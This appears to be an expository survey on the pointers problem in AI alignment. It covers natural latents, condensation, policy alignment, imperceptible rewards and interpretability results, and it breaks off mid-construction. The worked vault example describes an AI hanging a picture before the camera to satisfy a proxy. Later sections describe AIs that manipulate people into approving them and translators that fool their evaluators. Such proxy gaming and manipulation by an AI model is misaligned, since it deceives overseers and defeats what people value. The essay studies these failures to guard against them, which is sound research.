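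## The case for relying on variables that any adequate model must determine

A causal abstraction needs two models and a map between them, but for some variables, searching for a map might be unnecessary. If the observations require every adequate model to contain a variable, the human's and the AI's models already share it, however much they differ otherwise. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when an agent can count on this.

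One objection to relying on these variables is that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures, a worry popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this can happen but point out that concepts mostly converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the search for possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what would guarantee this convergence.

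### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on the joint distribution of two observables, X1 and X2, but may disagree about other observables. Each also has a latent variable that explains why X1 and X2 are correlated. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. In the pointers problem, Alice is the human, her latent variable is something she values, and Bob is the AI.

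A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent given its value:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ).

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. The set-up assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate. Λ satisfies redundancy if each observable is enough to determine it, so that there are functions f1 and f2 with

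Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of its photograph, since any one patch shows the colour. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

Few real variables meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows X. It is 0 if X determines Λ, and 1 if Λ is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. The redundancy error of Λ is the largest value of H(Λ | X) for any observable X. Its mediation error is the average number of bits that someone who knows Λ would still learn about X2 from X1.

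### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The main theorem concerns a mediator M and a redundant variable R over the same observables. M always determines R. To see why, hold M at one of its values. X1 and X2 are now independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But both of them are R, so they are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so R has a single value for each value of M. In the approximate case the errors add up:

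H(R | M) ≤ (mediation error of M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2).

If Alice's latent variable is natural, Bob's is guaranteed to determine it, because hers is redundant and his is a mediator. The translation is easy to construct. For each value of Bob's latent variable, we find the values of X1 that his model then allows and apply f1, which gives the same answer for all of them. This gives the part of the abstraction map τ that concerns Alice's variable, so nobody has to choose among rival maps.

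Alice has the guarantee only if her latent variable is natural. Bob might use X1 itself as his latent variable. This counts as a mediator, because X1 can't vary once X1 is given and so can't depend on X2. For the guarantee to hold in this case, X1 must determine Alice's variable. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine Alice's variable too, which gives the redundancy condition. A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that this argument assumes Alice's variable mediates. Without that assumption, a constant would qualify, since everything determines a constant.

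If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each latent determines the other, so they are the same variable up to a relabelling of values. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect many kinds of mind to settle on natural latents. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel will tend to keep only the smallest mediator, and one that must keep working after losing any single input will tend to track what is redundant.

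This is plausible, though similar representations can also arise for other reasons. Ziyin and Chuang studied a simplified type of neural network and proved that two such networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, a standard method, learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if their sizes and training data differ. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property. The training method therefore produces the agreement in this case, and human brains may not use that method.

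### Coins, gases and noise

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is about 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that, given the bias, the average uncertainty about that majority is at most twice this, or about 0.12 bits.

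The factor of two is unnecessary here because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. One of the two redundancy terms is therefore 0, and the bound tightens to 0.058. The true value is about 0.04.

Temperature comes closer to being a natural latent in its own right. In a container of gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be estimated very precisely from any moderately large chunk, so it is nearly redundant over the chunks. Chaotic motion scrambles everything else, so the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. Natural latents can also arise from differences in timescale. If one feature of a system almost never changes over some period while the rest of the system loses information about its past, that feature is approximately a natural latent between the system's earlier and later states.

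Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2 and the observables are independent given that shared value. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows how little noise it takes to violate these conditions. Two copies of a fair coin toss share exactly one bit. If a fresh toss replaces the second copy one time in a hundred, the two still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but every combination of values becomes possible, so only a constant can be computed exactly from either one.

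The sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how close a variable can come to meeting both conditions. It uses a milder measure of redundancy error, which is how much the second observable still reveals about the latent variable to someone who knows the first. For any latent variable and any pair of observables, the two redundancy errors add up to

I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + (mediation error),

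where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. So whatever people can't read from a single observable is either information beyond what the observables share, or a dependence that the variable fails to explain.

For two measurements that follow bell curves with correlation ρ, an exact mediator has an average redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This minimum rises toward half a bit as the measurements become more alike, until they are identical and it drops to 0. A variable that leaves some of the correlation unexplained can have a smaller redundancy error, but for nearly identical measurements, the larger of its mediation and redundancy errors is at least about 0.21 bits.

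The figure is also half a bit for the biased die, which Wentworth and Lorell list as an intuitive example of an approximate natural latent. If Alice and Bob each see a different long run of rolls, adding Bob's run would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however much data she already has. That may not matter much when the total is larger, as with a coin's bias, about which a thousand flips reveal more than four bits, but it would be a large part of the information about a variable that carries only a bit or two.

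The milder measure allows a latent variable to have some randomness of its own, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require the observables to determine it almost completely. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), they announced a proof that wherever a variable of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists with a comparable error. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof and published a new one in August 2026 as *Redux*. A reader's example shows that the stricter variable sometimes has to explain slightly less of the dependence than the looser one does, which is why the bound has to combine the two kinds of error. The result is useful in practice because the looser kind is fairly easy to look for in data. One searches for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and then works out what they have in common.

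### The vault with a scale

The variant of the vault with a scale has two observables, the screen C and the scale's reading W. Suppose the diamond is missing (S = 0) with probability 0.1 and, independently, a picture hangs in front of the lens (P = 1) with probability 0.01. In the AI's model, the light at the lens, V, is 1 if the diamond or the picture is there, and the observables are W = S and C = V. The AI's candidates for the owner's variable D are still S and V.

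S and V both mediate exactly between the screen and the scale. Given either one, the screen and the scale's reading are independent, because S fixes the reading and V fixes the screen.

Neither is exactly redundant. The scale determines S, but the screen doesn't quite. It shows a diamond with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, and in 0.001 of all cases this is false. When the screen shows a diamond, then, the chance that the diamond is missing is 0.001/0.901, or about 0.0011. The entropy of a variable with that chance is 0.0125 bits, so

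H(S | C) = 0.901 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.011 bits.

The screen determines V, but the scale doesn't quite. When it reads 1, V must be 1. When it reads 0, which happens with probability 0.1, there is a one per cent chance of a picture, with an entropy of 0.081 bits, so

H(V | W) = 0.1 × 0.081 ≈ 0.008 bits.

S and V each have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and these errors are around two per cent of that. Both variables therefore qualify as approximate natural latents, with V doing slightly better. The theorem's conclusion also holds, because each variable almost determines the other. They differ one time in a thousand, when the diamond is missing and the picture is up, which is the case the owner most needs the AI to get right.

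The small errors don't rule this out, because they are averages under a distribution in which pictures are rare, and an AI that chooses actions can change that distribution. If the AI takes V to be what the owner values, it has a strong reason to hang the picture, and doing so raises the probability of a picture from 0.01 to 1.

| Chance of a picture | Redundancy error of S (bits) | Redundancy error of V (bits) | How often S and V differ |
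|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.1 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0 | 1 in 10 |

One could require that a shared variable's errors stay small as the chance of a picture changes. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives this idea some support. It shows that a variable which stays approximately natural as the weights of a mixture of distributions change is also approximately natural in each distribution. The days with a picture and the days without one form such a mixture. In the vault, however, the requirement favours the wrong variable, because it would rule out the diamond (S) before the light at the lens (V). V's error never exceeds 0.1 bits and returns to 0 when the picture is always up, because V is then always 1. S's error climbs to 0.469 bits, its entire entropy.

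The choice of instruments matters more. S is an exact natural latent over two scales, and V is one over two monitors connected to the same camera. The theorem applies to both pairs, and someone has to decide which pair is relevant to what the owner cares about. Mediation and redundancy can't determine this, just as the two models' equations couldn't determine whether D was S or V.

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) start from people's ability to compare diverse observations, which they regard as innate. In the vault, diverse observations can separate S from V, which the screen alone would never do, but they don't show which of the two is D.

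Mediation and redundancy are also conditions on probabilities that do not refer to interventions, which is their main difference from causal abstraction. A τ-abstraction fails as soon as hanging the picture is an allowed intervention, whereas the errors of the two natural latents do not reveal the problem until pictures are common.

### Do humans and AIs meet the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observables. The vault's owner and the AI don't, because the owner's model rules out the scale reading 0 while the screen shows a diamond, and the AI's model gives that outcome a probability of 0.001. They agree closely about everything else, and one might expect approximate agreement to be enough.

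Natural latents are not, in general, robust to small differences between two agents' distributions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a million-bit message passes through a channel. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, is therefore only about 50 bits, since that much evidence would bring either agent to the other's view. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message and the second's is a constant. Both latents meet the conditions with negligible error, but they differ by a million bits.

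The same post offers a partial repair. If each agent's latent variable is constructed in a standard way, by resampling each observable given the others, the two variables roughly agree about what each value implies for the observables. The bound on the remaining disagreement gets worse as the number of observables grows. Wentworth also mentions a version of the theory that uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities and tolerates approximate agreement better.

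Some readers doubted that the example was a problem. They argued that two agents who each find the other's view this improbable live in very different worlds, and that people and AIs that have learned from roughly similar data probably don't differ this much. One reader added that the measure of distance should account for interventions, because shared concepts matter for controlling the world as well as for predicting it. The objection seems right about concepts like trees and temperatures, but it is less reassuring about an AI that has discovered a mechanism people have never thought of, since such a discovery can let the AI bring about at will something that people consider impossible.

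Another reader concluded that if the theorem could be extended to cover approximate agreement, even a superintelligent AI would share people's concepts in any domain where it didn't predict much better than they do. Wentworth agreed. But these are the domains where people least need the AI's superior model.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables. A person's observables might be what they see and hear, while a language model receives a sequence of text fragments. The person and the model could probably agree on some instruments to read, and the theorem needs only two. Which instruments they choose still matters, as the difference between the scales and the monitors shows.

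Redundancy may be the hardest condition for values to meet. A child's general happiness shows in the child's face, voice, appetite and sleep, so a parent could infer it from this week's observations or from next week's. Like the slow features of a changing system, it is therefore plausibly close to natural. The parent also cares about a brief pain that the child hides, which leaves no such traces. People can also care about a stranger's happiness, which may leave no trace in anything they will ever observe. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader said the remaining challenge is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. The necessity half of the theorem implies that if a valued variable isn't redundant, there is some AI that predicts perfectly well but whose latent variables don't determine it.

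When the assumptions hold, the benefit is considerable. The same reader described a human and an AI who start with the same predictions about some future observables. The human values a redundant variable, and the AI has a mediator. After the AI gathers evidence, the human can read the valued variable from the AI's latent variable without seeing the observables. Wentworth replied that he would expect the lack of robustness to cause trouble in exactly this kind of learning.

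The two authors regard the theory as part of a longer effort to understand agents in general, and they don't present it as a tool for today's systems. In the same discussion, one of them wrote that anybody trying to apply it directly to large language models was "probably very deeply confused".

### Condensation

A natural latent is one variable that all the observables in a set share. A world model contains many latent variables, most of which concern only a small part of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with all of them together. According to *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), the theory's central claim is roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts some data contain, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will find it.

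Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook that has a tag for any of those questions. The answers should be divided among the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so one notebook tagged for both subjects should explain them. Sorting the material into topics reduces what the clerk carries, whereas ordinary compression would pack everything into a single dense file that is useless until someone unpacks all of it.

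In the mathematical version, the questions become the given variables X1 to Xn, and the notebooks become latent variables, each of which contributes to some subset of the given ones. The score of a set of questions is the total entropy of the latent variables that contribute to any of them, each conditional on the more widely shared variables above it. This score can never be less than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the score equals that entropy for every set of questions.

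Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, give an example with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the previous ones does badly, because answering a question about one late point requires looking up nearly all the points before it. A much better model has variables for the common shape, the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster. It works because a single point gives a fair idea of where its cluster is. In a perfect condensation, it must be possible to determine a latent variable from any one of the given variables it contributes to, which is again a redundancy condition.

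Eisenstat proved that if two models are perfect condensations of the same given variables, each latent variable in either model, together with the more widely shared ones above it, determines the matching combination in the other. The approximate version of the theorem has extra terms for information that has leaked into neighbouring variables. Gillen and Chiang show that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case, in which one latent variable contributes to every observable and each observable's remaining detail has its own variable.

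A vault with two monitors and two scales shows what the more general theory adds. One good condensation has S contributing to all four instruments and V contributing only to the monitors. Another has V contributing to all four and S only to the scales. With pictures as rare as before, any set of questions takes at most 0.011 bits more than the minimum in the first condensation and 0.008 bits more in the second. Both condensations include S and V, whereas a single natural latent over all four instruments would have to be one or the other. The AI would have two clearly separate variables to offer the owner, but it still wouldn't know which one the owner means by D.

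Demski suggests thinking of the given variables as questions of interest, or as concepts that an agent already believes in, so they don't have to be observations. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski adds that the agents need to agree only that these variables exist, not on every question about them. A person could therefore include D itself among the given variables. But then the AI would have to recognise D before the theorem applied, so the pointers problem would remain.

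Demski also describes serious limits. Some sets of variables have no perfect or even approximate condensation. The theory accounts for the effort of retrieving information but not the effort of computing with it. The tags and the rule that visitors ask everything at once are important for the results but hard to justify on other grounds.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks at cases where the correspondence is looser. The one-to-one match requires latent variables that operate on clearly different scales. The position of a tree in a picture and the shape of one of its branches may be too close in scale if an observer needs to see the branch to judge the tree's shape. Eisenstat's simplest example is a random walk, in which each position is the last one plus a random step up or down. A modeller can choose some moments as landmarks, add further landmarks between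 them, and use the positions at those moments as latent variables. Two modellers who choose different moments won't have matching variables, but a few of one modeller's variables are enough to estimate any one of the other's fairly well. If human and AI concepts are related in this way, an AI could compute something a person values from a few of its own variables, but an engineer would have no single variable to monitor or set.

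## The case for judging by the human's own standards

An AI that models depression only as a set of linked symptoms could look for the most faithful translation between its own ontology and the human's, then serve the translated values. Demski thinks this approach, though natural from the helper's point of view, is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation. An AI that then settled for the best available one would be pursuing something nobody has much reason to want. Demski would rather it failed gracefully, and would like this to follow from the AI's goal instead of from a safeguard added later.

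Demski also doubts that the person the AI is meant to help should ask for a translation. This person wants to be rid of depression but can't hold the detailed model in mind, so they can't check a translation into it. They can still watch the AI, study its design, and form beliefs about whether it is reducing depression or trying to fool them. Demski's criterion relies on those beliefs, and says the AI should pursue people's values using models that, by those people's own standards, track what they care about.

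Demski gives the example of a practising psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology who has just won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. The theory has advanced the understanding of the whole brain and led to better drugs and therapies. You would probably trust this person more than yourself to diagnose depression and to judge fine degrees of it, even if you couldn't follow the theory. Your reasons would be in your own terms, because you know roughly what the training involves and what it looks like when patients get better. You can have a variable for depression without thinking that your own way of estimating it is the best. Demski adds that hidden variables may not objectively exist, so people have to decide what would count as tracking one more accurately.

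### Tracking the variable and not the estimate

The AI's estimate has to correlate with the true value of the variable, as the human conceives of it. Correlation with the human's own estimate is a different and much worse target. Suppose the vault's owner believes the diamond is there with probability 0.9. Unlike the owner in the original example, this one allows that a missing diamond might still appear on the screen half the time, for some reason the owner can't name. One AI reports whatever the screen shows. Another reads a scale, which the owner expects to be wrong one time in a hundred, whatever the screen is doing. The owner's beliefs then imply these correlations:

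| AI's report | With the diamond's presence | With the owner's estimate from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the screen | 0.69 | 1 |
| Reads the scale | 0.95 | 0.65 |

An owner who wants to know about the diamond should choose the scale. An AI whose goal was to agree with the owner would repeat what the screen shows, or would change the owner's mind. Once the owner trusts an AI, the two tend to agree anyway, because the owner adopts its reports. But making agreement the goal rewards deception, much as training on human verdicts did in the theorem of Lang and colleagues.

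Both columns use the owner's beliefs as the standard. Those beliefs can still favour the scale over the owner's own eyes, because the owner's model contains the diamond and the owner's estimate of it as separate things, and the owner can have beliefs about how well any report matches each.

Demski later made this kind of trust precise in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). One set of beliefs, P₁, endorses another, P₂, about a claim X if

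P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p.

In words, someone with beliefs P₁ would adopt p as their own probability for X if they learned that the other agent's was p. If Alice and Bob both think a coin is fair and only Bob sees it land, Alice endorses Bob's belief about the result. She only has to think that Bob is better placed to know the result than she is, even if he could be wrong.

Exact copying is too strict a test of trust, however. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, point out that principles requiring it become inconsistent when experts are unsure of their own expertise. They propose that you defer to someone when you would rather make any decision using their opinions than your own. *Local Trust*, a post based on their work, gives the example of a weather forecaster. You think there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. If you learned that the forecaster's figure was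 75 per cent, you would move only to 70, because you consider her a little overconfident at that level. You would still rather use her forecast than your own 40 per cent to decide any bet on rain. A patient can trust the psychiatrist in the same way and still add something from their own experience.

Trust doesn't always produce a ranking. Demski suggested comparing two advisers by asking whose answer you would keep after hearing both. A reader replied with a counterexample in which you guess how a hidden coin landed. Carol is wrong one time in a hundred, Bob is wrong one time in four, and a third adviser reveals only whether Carol is wrong. You would keep Bob's answer over the third adviser's, and Carol's over Bob's. But you would not always keep Carol's over the third adviser's, because if you learned that Carol was wrong, you would guess the opposite of what she said. So an AI that has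 to use the models people trust most may find that no single model comes first, and that it has to combine several.

### Approving of what the AI does

A person can also approve of an AI's way of acting without believing that it tracks any particular variable. Demski had proposed this in *Policy Alignment* (2018), at first under the name "policy approval". Let P_H be the person's probabilities and U_H their utility. In situation e, the AI should choose the action a that maximises

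Σ_s P_H(s | the AI does a in situation e) U_H(s),

where s runs over complete states of the world. An AI that translates the person's utility and then plans with its own model puts its own probabilities in place of P_H.

One reason to keep P_H and U_H together is that a person's choices don't show where one ends and the other begins. The decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker showed that one can shift weight between an agent's probabilities and its utilities without changing any decision. An owner who never inspects the lens may think a picture very unlikely, or may care very little if there is one. Both attitudes lead to the same behaviour, so an AI that tries to discard the beliefs and keep the values may mistake one for the other.

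Judging an AI by its owner's standards can seem to waste what the AI knows. In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, imagined an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how. It seems the AI should buy the ticket, even though its owner would object. Demski answered that this depends on whether the owner thinks the AI's lottery beliefs are reliable. An owner who does will approve of the AI buying tickets whenever it is confident, while an owner who thinks they are unreliable has no reason to want an AI that acts on them.

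The same reasoning lets the AI use knowledge the person lacks. If the person trusts some algorithm's beliefs more than their own, the AI can run the algorithm and act on its output. It can also search through far more plans than a person could. Demski concedes that people may be mistaken about which algorithms deserve this trust.

Demski proposes that the AI use the beliefs people endorse on reflection, rather than extract their ordinary beliefs, which are a poor basis for this, from behaviour or the brain. People have often had to rethink values that rested on things that turned out not to exist, and the AI should learn how people think such rethinking ought to be done. By their standards, it might be better to track depression more accurately, or to drop the concept and restate the concern in other terms. Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", doubted that this leaves anything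 definite to learn, since someone deeply confused about what probabilities are may have no beliefs that an AI should adopt uncritically. Demski replied that a person who recognises the confusion would want the AI to look for arguments that might resolve it, but admitted to having no full answer.

### Rewards for what nobody observes

Demski's criterion assumes that a hidden variable has a true value to track. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) worked out when an agent could learn to promote something it doesn't perceive. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward as it acts. But someone in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa may never see the result. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) also drop the assumption that rewards are always observable.

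Letting the reward depend on the hidden state of the world, the obvious approach, fails if two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations but assign reward to opposite actions. No amount of experience will then show which hypothesis is right. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world would behave identically whether or not the monster existed.

The solution is to define states by their observable consequences. An "instrumental state" specifies the probability of every possible series of observations, for every way the agent might act. Two situations that no experiment could distinguish count as the same state. The reward must vary continuously with the state, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the average of their rewards. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proves that for every such reward there is an experiment that is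 certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the experiment's start.

The experiment can ruin the thing being observed. In one of the post's examples, an agent wants paperclips inside a closed box and pulls levers to shape the metal. Opening a shutter reveals the metal but sends the machinery into chaotic motion, which spoils the shape. The agent has to learn from occasional looks and then keep the shutter closed, so it never sees the paperclips it values.

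This approach keeps the agent's possible actions and observations fixed and lets everything else in its ontology change. Each new model of the world implies some instrumental state, so the reward is defined in all of them and needs no translation. In the vault example, the owner could value what they would find if they opened the door, even if they never open it. This distinguishes a diamond from a picture of one. But if the owner could only ever watch the screen, and the picture would never come down, the two situations would be the same instrumental state and would have to get the same reward.

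Many people would reject that last result because they care whether a stranger suffered, even if no experiment could now reveal it. The approach also handles events after the agent's death poorly. A bodyguard robot may need to block a bullet with its own body, but if it observes nothing afterwards, the basic version assigns the same reward whether or not the person lives. Kosoy considers several fixes, including one in which an adviser supplies the values for states after death.

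A harder question is how to get such a reward from a person whose values are about diamonds or happiness. Kosoy suggests choosing the simplest extension of a reward defined in one ontology, and leaves the details open. In a later sketch, Kosoy gives the person a coarse model of the world with its own states and rewards, and with laws that are only partly specified. Every hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map to that model's states that respects those laws. This map is much like the abstraction map τ, but the person's own range of hypotheses supplies it, so nobody has to find it afterwards. Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should start from the person's beliefs as well as their values. The AI can still do better than the person because it has other sources of information and other means of acting, including a computer to reason with.

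### When people trust the wrong thing

People can be wrong about what tracks the truth. The owner in the original vault example was certain that the screen always matches the diamond. Demski's criterion would accept an AI that reports what the screen shows, because the owner believes such an AI tracks the diamond perfectly. The conditions for trusting an expert in *Local Trust* likewise concern how you would react to the expert's opinions, not whether the expert is reliable.

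The criterion therefore protects only people who allow for their own errors, as most people do, at least vaguely. They know that cameras fail and that thieves are clever, and this may be enough to make them prefer the scale even if their model has no variable for pictures. Kosoy, too, treats a person's model as a starting point for learning rather than a fixed account of the world. It is less clear what such a person should think of an AI's plan that involves possibilities they can't conceive of. *Policy Alignment* suggests describing the plan in a compact form, but acknowledges that even a short program could be beyond human understanding.

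An AI might also earn trust by manipulating people. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski distinguishes what people endorse from what is legitimate, meaning what they ought to endorse. An AI that searched for whatever people would endorse most strongly would probably find a weakness in their judgement and exploit it. Demski also describes an AI that fully accepts whatever its future, retrained self will believe. If it can predict that people will conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But if it could manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, it would treat that approval as valid too. Demski would train it to disregard feedback that it gets by manipulating people or by taking over the feedback process.

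This reply is reasonable, but it depends on an account of manipulation that nobody has. Demski expects legitimacy to be complex in the way human values are, and warns that an AI that avoids most kinds of manipulation but not all could still cause a catastrophe. The hope is that people and AIs would refine the idea together and make smaller errors as they did. One reader doubted this because people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and starting from different ones could lead to different conclusions.

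The criterion also gives no procedure for reading the AI's model. The quotation marks in Demski's definition of endorsement stand for a translation of P₂'s opinion into something P₁ can understand. A psychiatrist can say how depressed a patient is, but with a trained network, someone has to find or create an output that means "the diamond is in the vault". Rewarding good answers may produce an AI that predicts what its evaluators will say. *Complete Feedback* argues that partial feedback, such as feedback on input and output alone, can never rule out every unwanted hypothesis. Demski would add feedback on how the AI reasons and have the AI treat all feedback as fallible evidence about what people want, but this is still a research direction rather than a method.

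### Where translation and trust lead to different actions

Demski's criterion and translation therefore both need a way to connect the AI's model to the human's variable, and both aim to use the AI's better knowledge to serve the variable's true value. Wentworth accepts that human standards matter but is more hopeful about finding a general method of translation that would report an error where no match exists. He concedes that there is no obviously correct way to handle those errors. Demski's approach would handle them according to the standards people endorse.

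The two approaches can recommend different actions even when the translation is perfect. The owner who expects a thief every second night would bolt the door, for a utility of 0.9. The translating AI, whose records show a thief one night in a hundred, would leave it open and expect 0.99. Under policy alignment, the choice depends on how far the owner trusts the records. If the owner gives them probability w of being right, and otherwise sticks to one half, the owner's probability of a thief is 0.5 − 0.49w. Leaving the door open then has the higher expected utility only if w is above about 0.82.

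An owner with less confidence than that gives up 0.09 if the records are right, but the translating AI gives up 0.4 if the records are wrong and the owner's figure is correct. The comparison therefore depends on whether the owner or the AI is the better judge of the AI's reliability. The owner may well be worse than the AI at judging thieves and still have good reason not to rely on the AI's assessment of its own reliability.

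One participant in the discussion of *Policy Alignment* would combine the two approaches in an AI that plans using its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice departs too far from what people would approve of. In the vault example, the AI would show the owner its records before leaving the door open. Asking doesn't help if the AI must act at once. Demski describes a plan that the AI expects to do great good and people expect to do great harm, with no time to test either view. The translating AI would carry out the plan, while the policy-aligned one would not. Demski grants that a well-designed AI of either kind might have avoided that situation, since people want a say in large decisions about their future.

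## The sceptical case that a match can always be found

Translation and trust both require connecting the human's variables to the AI's model. If a determined search will always find a connection, whatever the AI's model contains, then finding one is no evidence about what the human's variables refer to. Philosophers have made such arguments for decades, and a 2025 theorem extends them to causal abstraction in neural networks.

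### Rabbits and rocks

Quine's worry about theories that make the same predictions but differ internally also applies to translation. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist can't find out which by asking whether this is the same gavagai as before, because the translation of "same" can also be changed to fit each meaning.

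Better predictions would not help the linguist. *ELK Thought Dump*, a post about finding out what an AI knows, similarly points out that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, treats its hypotheses as black boxes. Anyone who equates knowledge with successful prediction therefore has no way to look inside them.

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that looking inside a system may not show what it computes either. If running a computation only means going through states that someone can map to the computation's states, almost anything runs almost any computation. For example, if a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, we can label its first and third states A and its second and fourth states B. The rock then goes through the same sequence as a machine that alternates between A and B, but only because of how we chose the labels.

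Geiger and colleagues point out that these arguments assumed computations with a single undivided state at each moment and put few constraints on the mapping. The rock's labels cover only what happened, not what the rock would have done if it had started in state B. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that each part of the computation must correspond to a part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts. Causal abstraction has similar requirements, so it seemed to avoid the problem.

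### Making the teacher's answers true

In AI alignment, the worry arises when people train a translator to interpret an AI's internal states. Suppose a teacher answers many questions about the vault, and training rewards any interpretation that makes those answers true. A consistent set of sentences has many interpretations, because one can change what "diamond" stands for and adjust the other words to compensate. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true of something, which can be a collection of numbers. A large network contains many numbers, so the translator might find an unintended match among them.

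Someone who translates between French and Japanese can be corrected by speakers of both languages, but here only the teacher's answers count. Asking more questions would rule out interpretations that match those answers by coincidence, but training would still favour interpretations that reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a picture hangs in front of the lens, and the teacher looks at the screen and wrongly answers that the diamond is safe. A translator that reads D as V (the light at the lens) then scores better than one that reads D as S (the diamond itself).

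Requiring the answers to depend on the AI's internal state doesn't ensure that they convey what the AI knows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a translator that works out which situations a human would think possible and uses the AI's state as a random number to pick one of them. Its answers change with the AI's state but contain none of the AI's knowledge.

Interventions on an AI's internal state don't rule out wrong interpretations if an interpretation can redivide that state into variables in any way at all. We might expect a wrong interpretation to mispredict the effects of an intervention, but with that much freedom it can still predict them correctly.

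### The theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that gives the same answers. Its alignment map, φ, recarves each layer of the network with a separate reversible function. Each variable of the algorithm then has its own group of new coordinates, and the remaining coordinates are unassigned.

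To test a variable D, one runs the network on a base input and on a source input. One then copies D's coordinates from the source run into the base run, and undoes φ so that the network can continue:

h′ = φ⁻¹(d_source, r_base).

Here d stands for D's coordinates, r for the layer's other coordinates, and h′ for the altered activations. The network's output must match the algorithm's output when D takes its value from the source and everything else comes from the base. The tests use only values that some input can produce, possibly after earlier swaps.

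The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and nothing is rounded.
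- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it without a tie.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with one coordinate for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare coordinate in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

A tiny network for the vault is enough to show how the proof works. Its inputs are T (thief) and K (bolt). It has one hidden layer of two units, h1 and h2, which copy T and K. The screen goes blank if h1 − h2 is more than 0.5, and otherwise shows the diamond. The owner's model is the same as before, with D = 0 only for a thief and an unbolted door. The construction goes as follows:

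1. Give each of the four ordinary hidden states a code number.
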